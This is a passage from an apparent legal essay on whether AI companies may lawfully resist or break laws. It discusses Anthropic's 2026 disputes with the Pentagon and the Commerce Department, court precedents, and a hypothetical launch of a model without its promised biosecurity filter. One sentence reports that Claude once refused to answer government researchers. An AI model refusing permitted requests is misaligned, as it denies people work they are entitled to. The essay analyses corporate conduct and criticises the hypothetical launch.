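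Pace himself thinks automatic liability is too harsh. He discusses Dick's Sporting Goods, which announced after a school shooting in 2018 that it would stop selling rifles and shotguns to people under 21, and soon faced an age discrimination lawsuit. If the policy was illegal, a shareholder could sue the directors even though the law protects young customers. It seems odd to let shareholders enforce a law that wasn't written for them. Pollman also doubts that shareholders are good at enforcing such laws, since they often profit from the violation and may not know about it. In case 3, they might prefer to keep the extra sales and say nothing.

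OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have to weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but that purpose probably doesn't allow them to break the law. Delaware's rules for ordinary corporations also apply to public benefit corporations unless the statute makes an exception, and it makes none to the requirement that a corporation's business be lawful. The statute protects directors who strike the wrong balance between lawful choices, but not directors who knowingly break the law. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a public purpose can justify breaking the law. Public-benefit status is more useful to directors who want to resist lawfully, because it helps them justify turning down a profitable contract for safety reasons.

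### Lawful ways to resist

A company that objects to a law can often challenge it before breaking it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug makers challenged a federal rule about printing generic names on their labels. The government said they should wait until it enforced the rule against them. The Supreme Court let the challenge go ahead, because the companies would otherwise have had to choose between reprinting all their labels and risking serious penalties. A developer that thinks part of SB 53 is unconstitutional could ask a judge to block it, if the developer faced a real threat of enforcement.

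A company can also contest an order addressed to it. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. San Bernardino County, California, had issued the phone to an employee who, with his wife, killed 14 people. Apple publicly refused and filed its objection within the time the order allowed, so it broke no law, though many people took its refusal as defiance of the law. The government withdrew the case in March after someone else helped the FBI open the phone. Apple would have been in contempt if the judge had rejected its objection and it had still refused to help.

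A company normally has to challenge a court order before disobeying it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders who had marched despite a court order. They argued that the order was unconstitutional, but the Court held that they should have asked a judge to lift it first. California's state courts are more lenient if the order was invalid, but an order to switch on a filter that the company had promised to use would probably be valid.

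Companies can sometimes obtain a religious exemption. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court exempted Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, from paying for certain contraceptives that its owners considered immoral. The company sued in advance rather than break the rule and risk penalties of about $475 million a year. Scheuerman objects that the owners' beliefs prevailed over those of their workers. The case is of little use to AI developers. The statute the Court relied on applies only to federal law, so it offers no exemption from SB 53, and a secular belief about AI safety wouldn't qualify as religious.

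The simplest way for a company to resist is to refuse a contract. Companies are generally free to decline terms they dislike, even from the government. The main exception is when a law lets the government compel a sale. For example, the government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept orders for national defence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has had two serious disputes with the federal government in 2026. The first began as a contract disagreement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.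 Its CEO, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes and cancelled its contracts.

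Anthropic broke no law by refusing the department's demand to change their contract. Its restrictions were terms of that contract and had applied since the department began using Claude, and the department could buy from someone else. Conscientious refusal means refusing a legal command, and Anthropic had not received one, although Amodei appealed to conscience. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to comply or contest the order in court, because willfully disobeying a valid order under that Act is a crime.

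Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the first statute didn't cover the company. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person", not just from an adversary. The majority decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views.

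The government had shown the appeals court that Claude once refused to answer researchers at another agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found the department's concern reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute required a hostile motive. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", a passage Anthropic quoted in its request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

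Neither court found that Anthropic had broken the law. The appeals court decided only that the department could exclude it from defence contracts. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the full court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

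The two rulings suggest that the Constitution more reliably protects a company that criticises the government than one that refuses the government's terms. They also show that lawful resistance can cost far more than breaking the law. Anthropic presented evidence that the designation threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. SB 53 caps the penalty for one broken promise at $1 million.

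### Anthropic and the export controls

In the second dispute, the government did issue a legal command. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

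Anthropic still switched off both models for all its customers that day to make sure it complied. It said publicly that it disagreed. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called the action disproportionate. Company officials then went to Washington to argue their case. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026), and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 and access to Mythos 5 for a group of approved American organisations.

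Anthropic broke no law here either. Keeping the models running in protest might have satisfied several of Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience, but willfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a $1 million fine for each violation. By complying, Anthropic lost less than three weeks of access. The government also gave way without a lawsuit, though nobody outside the talks knows how much Anthropic's arguments contributed.

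### Whether case 3 is civil disobedience

The conduct of the company in case 3 doesn't meet Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, even though the company publicly breaks a law, SB 53, and its concern for vaccine research may be sincere.

The company wants researchers to have the model and isn't trying to change any law or policy, so its argument is closer to a necessity defence, which has its own problems. The launch is nonviolent in that the company attacks nobody, but it exposes strangers to the risk of a biological attack, whereas people at lunch-counter sit-ins mainly put themselves in danger. The company also earns money from every customer who prefers the model without the filter, and it hasn't offered to give up any of that money.

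Suppose the company fixed all of this by supplying the model free of charge to vaccine laboratories only, telling the Attorney General in advance, campaigning for an emergency exception in SB 53 and paying the penalty without contesting it. It would then look much more like a protester, but a more basic objection would remain. The company wrote the rule it was protesting against and could have lawfully changed it the same day. Rawls expects people to try lawful means first, and a company that skips such an easy one can't claim that it had no lawful option.

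Civil disobedience makes more sense against duties that a developer can't amend, such as reporting safety incidents or obeying a government order. Suppose a future law prohibited developers from telling the public about dangerous test results. A company could meet most of Rawls's conditions if it published the results anyway, left out details that would help an attacker and accepted the penalty. Scheuerman would still ask whose conscience it was acting on. The company would have no special defence in court, and its directors could face a claim for disloyalty.
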